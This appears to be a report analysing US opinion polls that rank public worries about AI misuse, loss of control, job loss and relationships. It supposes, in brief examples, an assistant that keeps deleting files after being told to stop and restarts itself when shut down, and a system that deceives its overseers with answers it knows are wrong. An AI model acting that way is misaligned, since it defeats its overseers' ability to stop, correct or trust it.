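# How the public ranks AI misuse against loss of control, job loss and other AI worries

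## The worries being compared and the questions that compare them

Opinion surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) often give people a list of dangers and ask how much each one worries them, or which one worries them most. Pollsters then publish the answers as a ranking, which might put fraud near the top, job loss close to it, and an AI that escapes human control lower down. The ranking can help people who want to warn the public about AI decide which danger to talk about first, but it depends a good deal on how respondents interpret the items.

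In September 2025, the American polling company Verasight asked 1,519 US adults "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" According to Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (dated May 2026), 86% were at least somewhat concerned about "misinformation in AI output", 82% about AI taking jobs from humans, 81% about bias and 67% about people forming relationships with AI. Misinformation's four-point lead over job loss is small, given the survey's margin of error of 3.3 points.

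The 86% includes people who gave the same answer but had different worries in mind. Some picture a faked video of a politician and worry about what other people will do with AI. Others picture a chatbot getting a drug dosage wrong and worry about a faulty product.

### Three kinds of worry

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. In *Study Report*, a survey write-up for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. explained the worry to respondents with the example of a scammer who clones a child's voice, calls the parent and asks for money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, says the system may work exactly as designed, and the risk comes from the human intent. Some definitions are narrower. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user having the system do harm against the intent of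 its developer. Read strictly, that excludes a government that orders a system for spying on its citizens and uses it as the developer planned. This report counts such surveillance as misuse, whoever built the tool.

Loss of control is the worry that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Pollsters also call this "rogue AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A small-scale example would be an assistant program, assigned to clear out old files, that keeps deleting after its owner tells it to stop and restarts itself when she shuts it down.

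One cause of this would be misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Google DeepMind's example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass its human overseers' checks, although the system knows they are wrong. The overseers could still switch that system off if they found out. People might also lose control of a perfectly obedient system because they had handed it so much work that they could no longer run things without it.

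The remaining kind, harm without intent, requires neither a malicious user nor a disobedient AI. A firm might lay off two clerks after buying a program that processes invoices correctly, or a student might rely on a chatbot for every essay and never learn to write one. Researchers tend to divide such harms into several categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has one category for mistakes, where the AI does harm without realising it, and another for structural risks, where no single agent is at fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls harms that emerge from complex interactions "systemic". A single category is enough for comparing public worries.

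(Somebody might object that employers sack people on purpose. One respondent in a survey by the polling company Civiqs wrote that AI held no terrors, but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it" did. Fair enough. Still, the employer in the usual story is after cheaper work, and the clerk's lost income is a by-product. The scammer is after the parent's money, and the parent's loss is the whole point.)

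Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. It differs from these kinds of worry because it is defined by how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause. A person who fears extinction from AI may be thinking of terrorists with an AI-designed virus or of AI systems that people can no longer control.

### Hard cases

"Misinformation" is the hardest item to compare across the surveys. Verasight's phrase "in AI output" suggests plain errors, though it doesn't exclude other kinds of misinformation. Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 worries in October 2025, including "AI misinformation (including deepfakes)", which the study defined to include fabricated text and swarms of bots that pose as humans. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video, usually of real people, so this item describes misuse or something close to it. Misinformation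 came first in both surveys, but the wordings describe rather different dangers, so the two results don't confirm a single finding.

Specialists don't classify these errors consistently either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information under "malfunctions", along with loss of control. By the definitions above, a chatbot's invention of a court case is unintended harm but not loss of control, because people can still switch the chatbot off.

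Weapons are hard to classify because the same armed drone can do all three kinds of harm. A commander can send it against a village, its software can mistake a bus for a troop carrier, or it can go on choosing targets after its operators have recalled it. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, says more generally that dangerous capabilities can cause large-scale harm through human use, a misaligned system or a failure. The relevant item in Travis M.'s list is "Slaughterbots", and its short definition describes weapons that kill "without meaningful human oversight", which sounds like loss of control. About half the participants also read a longer description, which covers autonomous drones in the war in Ukraine and future swarms that attack cities, and sounds more like people waging war. An analyst comparing misuse with loss of control therefore can't clearly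 assign the answers to either.

The same study's item on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at everything) has a similar flaw. Respondents who read the longer description might be frightened by either the possibility that one person in command of such a system could control the world or the question, raised next, of whether anyone could control the system at all.

Hacking used to look like a simple case of misuse, because a hacker was a person. 960 WELI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos, from 9 to 13 October 2026. It found that 73% saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses. The hacking result could refer to people using AI or to AI acting alone. Two weeks earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's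 *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. With such warnings in the news, some of the 73% may well have pictured an AI breaking in by itself. That reading is less likely for an older question in Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks*, which asked about "cyberattacks with AI", because "with" suggests a person using AI.

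That item drew 85%. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports the same figure for "loss of human oversight in AI use," from the same July and August 2025 survey and on the same scale. "Oversight in AI use" may just as well bring to mind a bank that lets software refuse loans with no employee looking at the file, even though that software is following its instructions, so the matching figures don't establish that people worry equally about misuse and loss of control.

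A worry about "control" can mean at least three things in these surveys: that governments and companies fail to supervise the technology, that people delegate too many decisions to it, or that the AI disobeys. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People who distrust AI companies and people who fear a machine revolt can both agree with that, so the figure is good evidence that people want the government to act but a weak measure of the fear of rogue AI.

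Delegation is the subtlest of these. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reproduces the AI risk repository's description of "loss of human agency", which begins with humans delegating key decisions to AI systems. Travis M.'s item on "ceding of more and more control to AIs" is close to it, with examples such as software that picks which videos people watch next. The AI systems in these examples don't disobey anyone. A workable rule, though one that respondents aren't given, is to treat delegation as harm without intent (a form of dependence) as long as people could take the decisions back, and as loss of control once they couldn't.

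### When one item changes sides

The borderline items are large enough to matter, and the Civiqs survey allows a rough estimate of their size. Between April and August 2025, Civiqs asked Americans "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" and collected 4,565 answers in their own words. AI software helped sort the answers into eleven groups, and staff reviewed the result. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) places each respondent in only one group, according to the concern they expressed most strongly, so the percentages add up to 100.

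Civiqs did not sort its groups into the three kinds of worry, but most of them can be sorted that way. Misuse covers malicious use (14%), deepfakes and identity fraud (8%) and privacy (7%). Harm without intent covers dependence (11%), jobs and the economy (9%), bias (7%), the environment (2%) and education (1%). Loss of control covers "lack of control and regulation" (12%) and AI that becomes autonomous (8%). The largest group, "misinformation, mistakes, and false output" (21%), does not fit clearly under any one of the three.

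| Kind of worry | Misinformation counted as error | Misinformation counted as deception |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 29% | 50% |
| Harm without intent | 51% | 30% |
| Loss of control | 20% | 20% |

The same answers can therefore make either kind of worry the public's leading one, by 20 points or more, depending on which kind includes the misinformation group. Privacy and bias could also be classified either way, since people fear data thieves as well as careless companies, and some suspect programmers of slanting the output deliberately. But moving those two doesn't change which kind comes first.

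The error column is probably closer to the truth. Most of the answers Civiqs quotes from this group are about invented sources and bad advice, although one complains about how easy it has become to spread falsehoods. Misuse would equal harm without intent only if 11 of the 21 points came from answers about deception, and the quoted answers give little sign of that.

The 20% for loss of control is generous because it includes the 12% whom Civiqs describes as wanting more testing, monitoring and regulation and distrusting the companies' motives. Only the other 8% fear an AI that acts for itself, and many of them mention the *Terminator* films. Loss of control comes last whether or not the larger group is counted. The question's wording may also affect the whole comparison, because Civiqs asked in what ways AI is "unsafe", and a person who dreads losing a job to AI might not think of that as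 a safety issue.

### The question formats

In a rating question, people score each worry separately, so a respondent can be extremely concerned about every item. Verasight's "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" is typical. Pollsters usually publish the share of people at or above some point on the scale, such as "at least somewhat concerned". Others publish an average. Travis M., for example, converted the answers to numbers from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") and ranked the worries by their means.

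In a choice question, people pick from a list of worries. If they can pick only one, the wording might be "Which of these worries you most?", and the shares picking each worry add up to about 100%.

When a question lets each person choose up to three items, the shares can add up to as much as 300%. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans which dangers were the most likely to cause human extinction and told them, "Please select up to three". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 domains of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, a figure that shouldn't be compared with the 86% from a rating question.

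A head-to-head question offers a choice between two items. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose the agents. Quinnipiac separated misuse from loss of control in the question itself, so no one has to guess what "hacking" or "control" meant.

In an open question, such as the one Civiqs asked, people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so they aren't prompted with worries they hadn't thought of. Whoever reads the answers must then sort them, deciding, for example, whether "it spreads false information" is a complaint about people who use AI to deceive or about the chatbots themselves.

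## Misuse against AI acting on its own

Misuse seems to worry more Americans than AI acting on its own. In a head-to-head question that Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, 52% chose misuse as the greater worry and 33% chose AI agents. Two longer lists of worries, one from the AI company Anthropic and the other from Clearer Thinking, show the same order, though the comparison is less direct. The size of the lead is less certain, and many of the people who put misuse first also fear the AI itself.

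### The direct choice

Both options in Quinnipiac's question involve harm to humanity and differ only in who or what causes it. This is an advantage over most lists, which tend to compare a minor misuse, such as a scam call, with an enormous catastrophe, so a difference in the answers could come from the size of the harm as easily as from its cause. We still can't tell from the answers why people chose as they did, since someone might choose misuse because it seems more likely or because it seems worse.

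Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% offered no opinion. Even if everyone in that 12% had leaned towards the agents, misuse would still have led by 52 to 45.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the lead either. A poll's margin of error applies to one percentage at a time. The margin on a lead is wider, because each person who switches sides takes a vote from one option and gives it to the other. In a survey in May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers. They reached 1,316 adults, and the margin of error was 3.4 points. With a September sample of similar size and design, the margin on the lead would be about 6 points, far less than 19. (The lead's standard error is √((0.52 + 0.33 − 0.19²)/n), where the effective sample size n is about 830, and the margin is 1.96 times that.)

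Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The figures show how many people found misuse more worrying, but not how much more, because the question only asked them to choose. The result would be the same if everyone in the 52% found misuse only slightly more worrying than AI acting on its own.

The two options also partly overlap. An autonomous agent may be working for the criminal who released it, and a respondent who pictures that case could reasonably choose either answer. "Humans" is also a broad word. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of executives rather than fraudsters. If they feared that executives would do harm on purpose, that is still a worry about misuse, but if they feared that reckless executives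 would lose control of their product, it is closer to a worry about loss of control, with a human to blame.

### Fearing both

The same survey found that 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is compatible with only a third choosing the agents, because respondents rated their concern in the survival question, while those worried about both dangers could pick only one in the choice question.

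The two groups must overlap. About 48% of adults gave an answer other than "humans" to the choice question. Even if all of them were among the 73% who fear for human survival, that would leave 25% of adults who have that fear and find human misuse more worrying. The true share is probably higher. It would be about 38% if people who fear for human survival chose "humans" at the same rate as everybody else.

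Other polls from that month found similarly high fear. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% thought the risk was very small or nil. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's 33% is the share who fear AI acting on its own more than they fear other people using AI, so it is a poor estimate of how many Americans fear AI acting on its own.

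Most people who worry more about misuse also want the government to set rules for AI developers, not just deal with criminals. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% of adults supported making developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Since at most 14% didn't support this, at least 38 of the 52 points for misuse came from people who did, or nearly three-quarters of that group.

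### Two longer lists

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, asked far more people a less direct question. Its survey, run by YouGov, covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the bottom point as worried. The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points.

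Job loss was the most common worry, at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries, and respondents cited both, as well as terrorism, more often than AI "going rogue". A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last of the 20 harms, at 27%, according to Anthropic's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

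The text of Anthropic's results also limits how large the gap could be. For all but three of the harms, a majority of respondents were "not worried". Those three must be the ones above 50%, so criminal use, surveillance and terrorism each drew between 27% and 50% and led rogue AI by at most about 23 points. The Decoder writes that Americans worry "far more" about misuse, a description that best fits gaps near the top of that range.

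Anthropic sells AI and has views about its dangers, so its role in the survey could have biased the results. YouGov found the respondents, but Anthropic published the results and decided who counted as worried. It isn't obvious which way a bias would run. Anthropic might be glad to find that people worry more about criminals misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, as Landymore recounts, and rogue AI ranking last does little to help that case. Quinnipiac, a university that doesn't sell AI, got the same order from a different question. I would be surprised if Anthropic's role explained the order, though it could have affected the size of the gap.

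The item's wording is a bigger problem. "Criminal use" can cover anything from a fake invoice to a bank robbery, while the destruction of civilisation is a single extreme outcome. A person might well worry that an AI system will ignore its instructions and wreck a hospital's records, but not select the destruction of civilisation as a concern. The 27% therefore probably understates worry about loss of control in general. Asking about personal concern may have lowered the figure further. When Travis M. asked about AI's effects on people's own lives, 35% chose one of the two highest levels of concern, compared with 55% for its effects on society.

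In that study for Clearer Thinking, the 403 participants saw the 16 worries one at a time in random order. The table ranks the worries from highest to lowest average concern. The right-hand column applies the earlier definitions of misuse, loss of control and harm without intent, and is not part of the study.

| Rank | Worry | Kind of worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misuse |
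| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Harm without intent |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Misuse or harm without intent |
| 6 | "Slaughterbots" (autonomous weapons) | Misuse or loss of control |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Harm without intent or loss of control |
| 8 | Ideological bias | Misuse or harm without intent |
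| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Harm without intent |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Harm without intent |
| 11 | Inequality | Harm without intent |
| 12 | Secret use of AI, as in school essays | Misuse |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Misuse or loss of control |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Harm without intent |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Harm without intent |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | None of these |

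Misuse takes the top three places, but no item on the list is purely about loss of control. The three that come closest, ranked sixth, seventh and thirteenth, can each be read another way. So the study is good evidence that people worry more about deepfakes, scams and authoritarian control than about those three items, but weaker evidence about loss of control itself.

Misuse doesn't always rank high. Students who hand in chatbot essays as their own are deliberately deceiving their teachers, but that worry ranked twelfth, one place above superintelligence. People evidently care about the effects of misuse as well as the intent behind it.

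Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, but its average was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned") on the scale from 0 to 4, as was the average for every other worry except AI suffering. As in the Quinnipiac poll, a worry can rank low and still be widespread.

### How firm the order is

Travis M. calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average, a range built to contain the true average in 95% of samples. Many neighbouring worries have overlapping intervals, so the one-place lead of slaughterbots over ceding control is weak evidence of a real difference. Job loss, in fourth place, is the only lower-ranked worry whose interval overlaps with any of the top three. The top three's lead over both ceding control and superintelligence is therefore unlikely to be noise, at least among these participants, but the six places between ceding control and superintelligence may be partly noise.

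The overlapping intervals make the ranking look somewhat less certain than it is, because the same people rated every item. People who worry more tend to score both items in a pair higher, and subtracting one score from the other cancels out that tendency. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48. At that correlation, if the two items' scores are about equally spread out, their averages differ significantly once the gap exceeds √(2 × (1 − 0.48)), or about 1.02, times the half-width of one interval. The intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice the half-width, so some pairs with overlapping intervals would probably differ significantly in a direct test.

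The makeup of the sample is a more serious limit than its size of 403. Participants came through Positly, Clearer Thinking's own platform for recruiting study participants, and 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI, while only one person claimed none. Confidence intervals account for chance variation in a random sample, but people who sign up for online studies aren't a random sample of the country. Reassuringly, Travis M. found no relation between people's stated knowledge of AI and their overall concern, but people who know less could still rank the worries differently.

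Few personal traits predicted the answers. None of the top three worries had a correlation above 0.15 with age, politics, education or any other trait in the study. People who called themselves spiritual were a little more concerned about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20, or about 4% of the variation) and slaughterbots (0.25), but politics predicted neither concern. The Politico poll did find a modest party difference on whether AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

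### Whether explanation changes the answers

Perhaps superintelligence ranks low because a short label doesn't explain what a machine that outperforms humans at everything would be, whereas most people already know what a scam is. Travis M. came close to testing this by randomly assigning 203 participants to read the longer descriptions and the other 200 to read only one sentence about each worry. For superintelligence, the longer text explained why a system with a simple goal might resist anyone who tried to stop it, and ended with the possibility that everything on Earth would die.

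Average concern was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra detail did not affect people's concern, and that including it is unlikely to skew survey results much.

This goes further than the result allows. A 95% interval centred on 0.14 that includes zero must also reach at least 0.28, so a modest effect remains possible. More importantly for the ranking, the comparison averages all 16 worries. If the longer text had raised concern about superintelligence by a full point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by a sixteenth of a point, or 0.06, far too little for this test to detect. An analyst would have to compare the two groups item by item to find out whether explanation moves superintelligence up the ranking.

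Open-ended questions avoid the problem of unfamiliar labels, but they have produced different rankings of misuse and loss of control. In the answers Civiqs collected, misuse led loss of control by at least 29% to 20%, while in the Pew Research Center's open-ended answers, control ranked above malicious use.

### After the summer of 2026

Anthropic and Travis M. both collected their answers in late 2025, before the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. Those incidents might have narrowed the gap between misuse and AI acting on its own. Measuring that would require asking the same question before and after, and no earlier poll appears to have used Quinnipiac's wording. Quinnipiac's September release compares some results with those from March but gives no earlier figure for the choice between humans and agents. Its March summary covered jobs, education, health care, politics and the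 military, and didn't mention that choice.

Comparisons between different surveys are mostly misleading. In late 2025, 27% of Anthropic's respondents worried about rogue AI, and in September 2026, 73% of Quinnipiac's were concerned about human survival. Much of that 46-point difference must come from the questions. Anthropic had people pick harms from a long list and kept those who answered "don't know" in the total. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is much easier to agree with.

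Job loss gives a rough estimate of how much the change of survey matters, because opinion about it probably didn't change much in two months. In Verasight's September 2025 survey, 82% were concerned about AI taking jobs, and soon afterwards 64% of Anthropic's respondents were worried about job loss. If the change of survey can lower the job loss figure by 18 points, it could lower the rogue AI figure by a similar amount. It is less likely to account for all 46 points, so fear of AI itself may well have grown, though these figures don't show by how much.

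The direct evidence of a trend is mixed. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac found 53% in September, so there was no visible change over the summer. But fear of rogue agents could grow without people expecting more harm in their own daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, describes a rise in its headline. Ortutay and Sanders call the risk of AI evading human control an increasingly pressing concern, but they are describing the public debate and give no earlier poll figure for comparison.

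Even a large rise in the fear of rogue AI wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, because worries about AI tend to go together. In Travis M.'s data, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers on all 16 worries. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every one of the 20 harms. Both findings compare different people at one time, so they can't prove that one person's worries rise together. But if the news made Americans warier of AI in general, their worry about misuse may have grown too. Some may also have blamed the incidents on the companies that built the agents, which would give them a reason to answer "humans".

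The timing makes the Quinnipiac result more telling. Rogue agents were in the news, and so were the industry's own warnings, which most people apparently took seriously. In the Politico poll that Landymore describes, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. This was probably the most favourable moment for rogue agents to come out ahead in a head-to-head question, but misuse still led by 19 points, though its lead may have been larger in the spring.

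Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, and the first wave is a baseline from before the incidents. If the next wave keeps the same harms and the same way of counting, the most useful measure will be the gap between rogue AI and criminal use, because the percentage for rogue AI could rise a good deal without changing that gap.

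## Where job loss and other harms without intent fall

Someone who worries more about misuse than about AI acting on its own may still worry most about jobs. In Anthropic's survey, job loss came first at 64%, at least 14 points ahead of criminal use and surveillance. In several other surveys, some form of misuse came first and job loss was a little way behind, so neither can safely be called the public's top worry about AI.

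### Job loss against misuse

Misuse clearly came first in a poll that Ipsos (2025) ran for Reuters. From 13 to 18 August 2025, it asked 4,446 US adults how concerned they were about four consequences of AI. Ipsos drew the respondents from a panel it recruits by random sampling instead of taking volunteers, and the margin of error was 1.5 percentage points.

| Worry | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
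|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals using AI to cause political chaos | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| AI putting too many people out of work permanently | 30% | 41% | 71% |
| AI companions replacing in-person relationships | 33% | 33% | 66% |
| The amount of electricity AI requires | 28% | 33% | 61% |

Some respondents may have taken "rivals" to mean Russia and others the opposing party, but political chaos is a worry about misuse either way. It leads job loss by 6 points among people who were at least somewhat concerned and by 11 points among the very concerned.

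Counting only the very concerned also drops job loss to third place, behind AI companions. Among Democrats, 36% were very concerned about each, but more Republicans were very concerned about companions than about job loss (34% to 27%), as were more independents (31% to 27%). The overall gap of 3 points is small but probably real. By the formula applied earlier to Quinnipiac's lead, the margin of error on that gap would be about 2.5 points even in the worst case, in which nobody was very concerned about both.

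The jobs item is strongly worded. A person who expects layoffs followed by new kinds of work could truthfully say they aren't concerned about "too many" people losing work "permanently". Verasight's milder item, about AI taking jobs from humans, drew 82% a month later.

*Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), Ipsos' announcement of the results, includes the 71% figure for job loss but omits the 77% figure for political chaos. Anyone who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that job loss was the public's main worry.

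This ranking leaves out loss of control because Ipsos measured it with a different question. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that AI "will have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control", and 67% did. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 71% for job loss, because 18% answered "don't know" to the control question, an option that the concern questions didn't offer. Among people who gave an opinion, 83% agreed about control and 72% were concerned about permanent job loss. People can also agree that AI will have uncontrollable consequences without worrying much about them.

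Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans about AI again in 2026, but Reuters' accounts contain no new figures for the four worries, so they don't show how job loss ranked against political chaos a year later. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) covers a June poll on household job loss and the spread of AI. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a September poll on AI's effect on society and on whether companies do enough to prevent serious harm.

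The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), an academic survey from the summer of 2026, includes misuse and job loss on one list. In it, 1,320 US adults said what impact they expected AI to have on six areas over the next ten years. The share expecting a negative impact was 69% for privacy and data security, 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs, 51% for the accuracy of news and information online, 48% for environmental protection and 40% for education.

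Privacy is mainly a worry about misuse. Its 11-point lead over jobs is well outside the margin of error, while the 3-point gap between children's safety and jobs could be chance. Adults under 30 ranked jobs second, at 69%, behind privacy at 72%.

Hacking, which is at least partly a misuse worry, also ranked above job loss in the October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. In Travis M.'s study, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked above job loss too. Clearer Thinking's summary calls the study's top three worries "substantially more worrying" than the rest of the list, but that is too strong for job loss, whose confidence interval overlaps with those of the top group.

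The blog article *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026) reports that fraud ranked first in a JL Partners poll of more than 3,000 Americans, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. In the poll, 37% of respondents named AI-powered fraud among their top three concerns, and 18% named AI showing political bias. If everyone named three concerns, the shares add up to 300%, and since none exceeded 37%, the list must have had at least nine concerns. Fraud outranked job loss only if job loss was on that list. Even then, the evidence is weak because the blog reports the poll second-hand.

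Job loss can also rank below another unintended harm. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a question in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% chose the risk of blackouts and 21% chose job loss. Electricity had come last in the August 2025 poll for Reuters, but Ipsos had asked about the amount of electricity AI requires, which is harder to resent than a higher bill.

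Similar worries about misuse can rank above job loss in one survey and below it in another. Travis M.'s participants put scams and authoritarian control above job loss in October 2025, while Anthropic's respondents, surveyed over the next two months, put criminal use and surveillance well below it. Travis M.'s small, self-selected sample may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also asked about harms that concerned people personally, which may explain some of it. Someone answering that question might name a layoff, which would hurt their family, even if they see authoritarian control as a danger to the country.

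### Whose job is at risk

That explanation works only if people who worry about job loss feel personally exposed to it, and many don't. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. It found that 29% were at least somewhat worried, 41% were not, and 30% weren't working, so about 41% of people with a job were worried.

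Worry about job loss is higher when the question covers more people. The June poll of 4,531 people reported by Reuters found that 53% worried AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. In the August 2025 poll, 71% worried about permanent job loss across society. These polls differ in method and date, so the exact differences between them mean little, but the direction fits earlier research. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, found that most people there didn't expect AI to replace them in the next few years, even though job loss was already among the most prominent risks people saw in AI.

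Fear for one's own job therefore can't explain all of Anthropic's 64%. Some respondents must have counted a son's prospects or their town's future as a personal concern. The question's personal wording may still have favoured job loss over surveillance, since most people have a relative who works.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in their worry about jobs in their own household than in their concern about permanent job loss in general. Reuters reports that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans are worried about jobs in their household, a gap of 14 points. In August 2025, 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans were concerned about permanent job loss, a gap of 8 points.

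### Rising expectations of job loss

A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and rose by 3 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. Among adults aged 45 to 59, 84% do. The overall figure was 73% in 2025 and 75% before that, so part of the latest rise reversed a dip. Gallup's figure is higher than Pew's even though it covers a shorter period, perhaps because 14% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure.

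Gallup presents this result under a heading about rising "concern", but the respondents were predicting what AI would do, not saying whether it worried them. A retired plumber may be certain that AI will eliminate call-centre jobs without being worried about it. The answer "fewer jobs" also covers both small and large losses.

Pew's figures show that expectations of job loss can rise without a similar rise in overall concern about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expected fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell from 56% to 47%. Among adults under 30, both shares rose sharply, with concern going from 39% to 55%. Across all adults, the expectation of job loss rose by 7 points, while concern barely changed, from 51% to 52%.

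Asking people whether they are concerned about job loss is more useful for a ranking of worries than asking whether they expect it. In December 2025, 77% of 1,000 registered voters were concerned that AI would take jobs, up from 70% the previous July and 68% in June 2023 (Napolitan News Service, 2025). With samples of about that size, changes of 7 and 9 points are unlikely to be due to chance, so concern about job loss probably grew over that period.

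Even so, job loss may not have moved up the list, because its rank also depends on the other worries. In August 2025, concern about political chaos was at 77% and concern about job loss was at 71%. If concern about job loss then rose by 7 points and nothing else changed, job loss would rank first by one point, but if concern about political chaos also rose by 2 points, job loss would stay second.

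General unease about AI did grow, so other worries may have grown too. Reuters reports that in June 2026, 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. In Gallup's surveys, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40%.

But one concern about AI can also grow without the others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned largely the same people in early 2026 and again that summer. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). Worry about job loss could also have grown faster than other worries. To check, a pollster would have to repeat a whole list of worries with the same wording, but the Pew, Gallup and Napolitan trends each track only job loss.

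Asking people to choose their biggest worry would add a further complication, because nearly everyone can share a worry that few rank first. In the Napolitan survey, 77% were concerned about AI taking jobs. Two months later, RealClearPolling described a poll in which only 21% picked job loss as their biggest concern.

### Relationships and dependence

Damage to relationships, like job loss, is a harm without intent that can compete with misuse. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to act on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The foundation had a motive to look for personal worries, since its *On the Razor's Edge*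 (2025) announced the survey as a guide to the groups closest to taking civic action.

With some 10,000 respondents, a gap of 3 points is unlikely to be chance, but it is an average over five countries, and the order could differ in any one of them. In the August 2025 poll for Reuters, 71% of Americans were concerned about permanent job loss and 66% about AI companions replacing relationships. Companions ranked higher only in the share who were very concerned, as the table above shows. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the 66% as support and conclude that such figures "match or exceed" concern about job displacement.

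Other American surveys put relationships further behind. Verasight found 67% concerned about people forming relationships with AI, 15 points below its figure for jobs, and the same worry ranked fifteenth of 16 in Travis M.'s study. The wording of the items may explain the difference. Respondents might find people "forming relationships with AI" sad or silly but not alarming, whereas Ipsos asked about AI companions replacing in-person relationships, which involves a loss.

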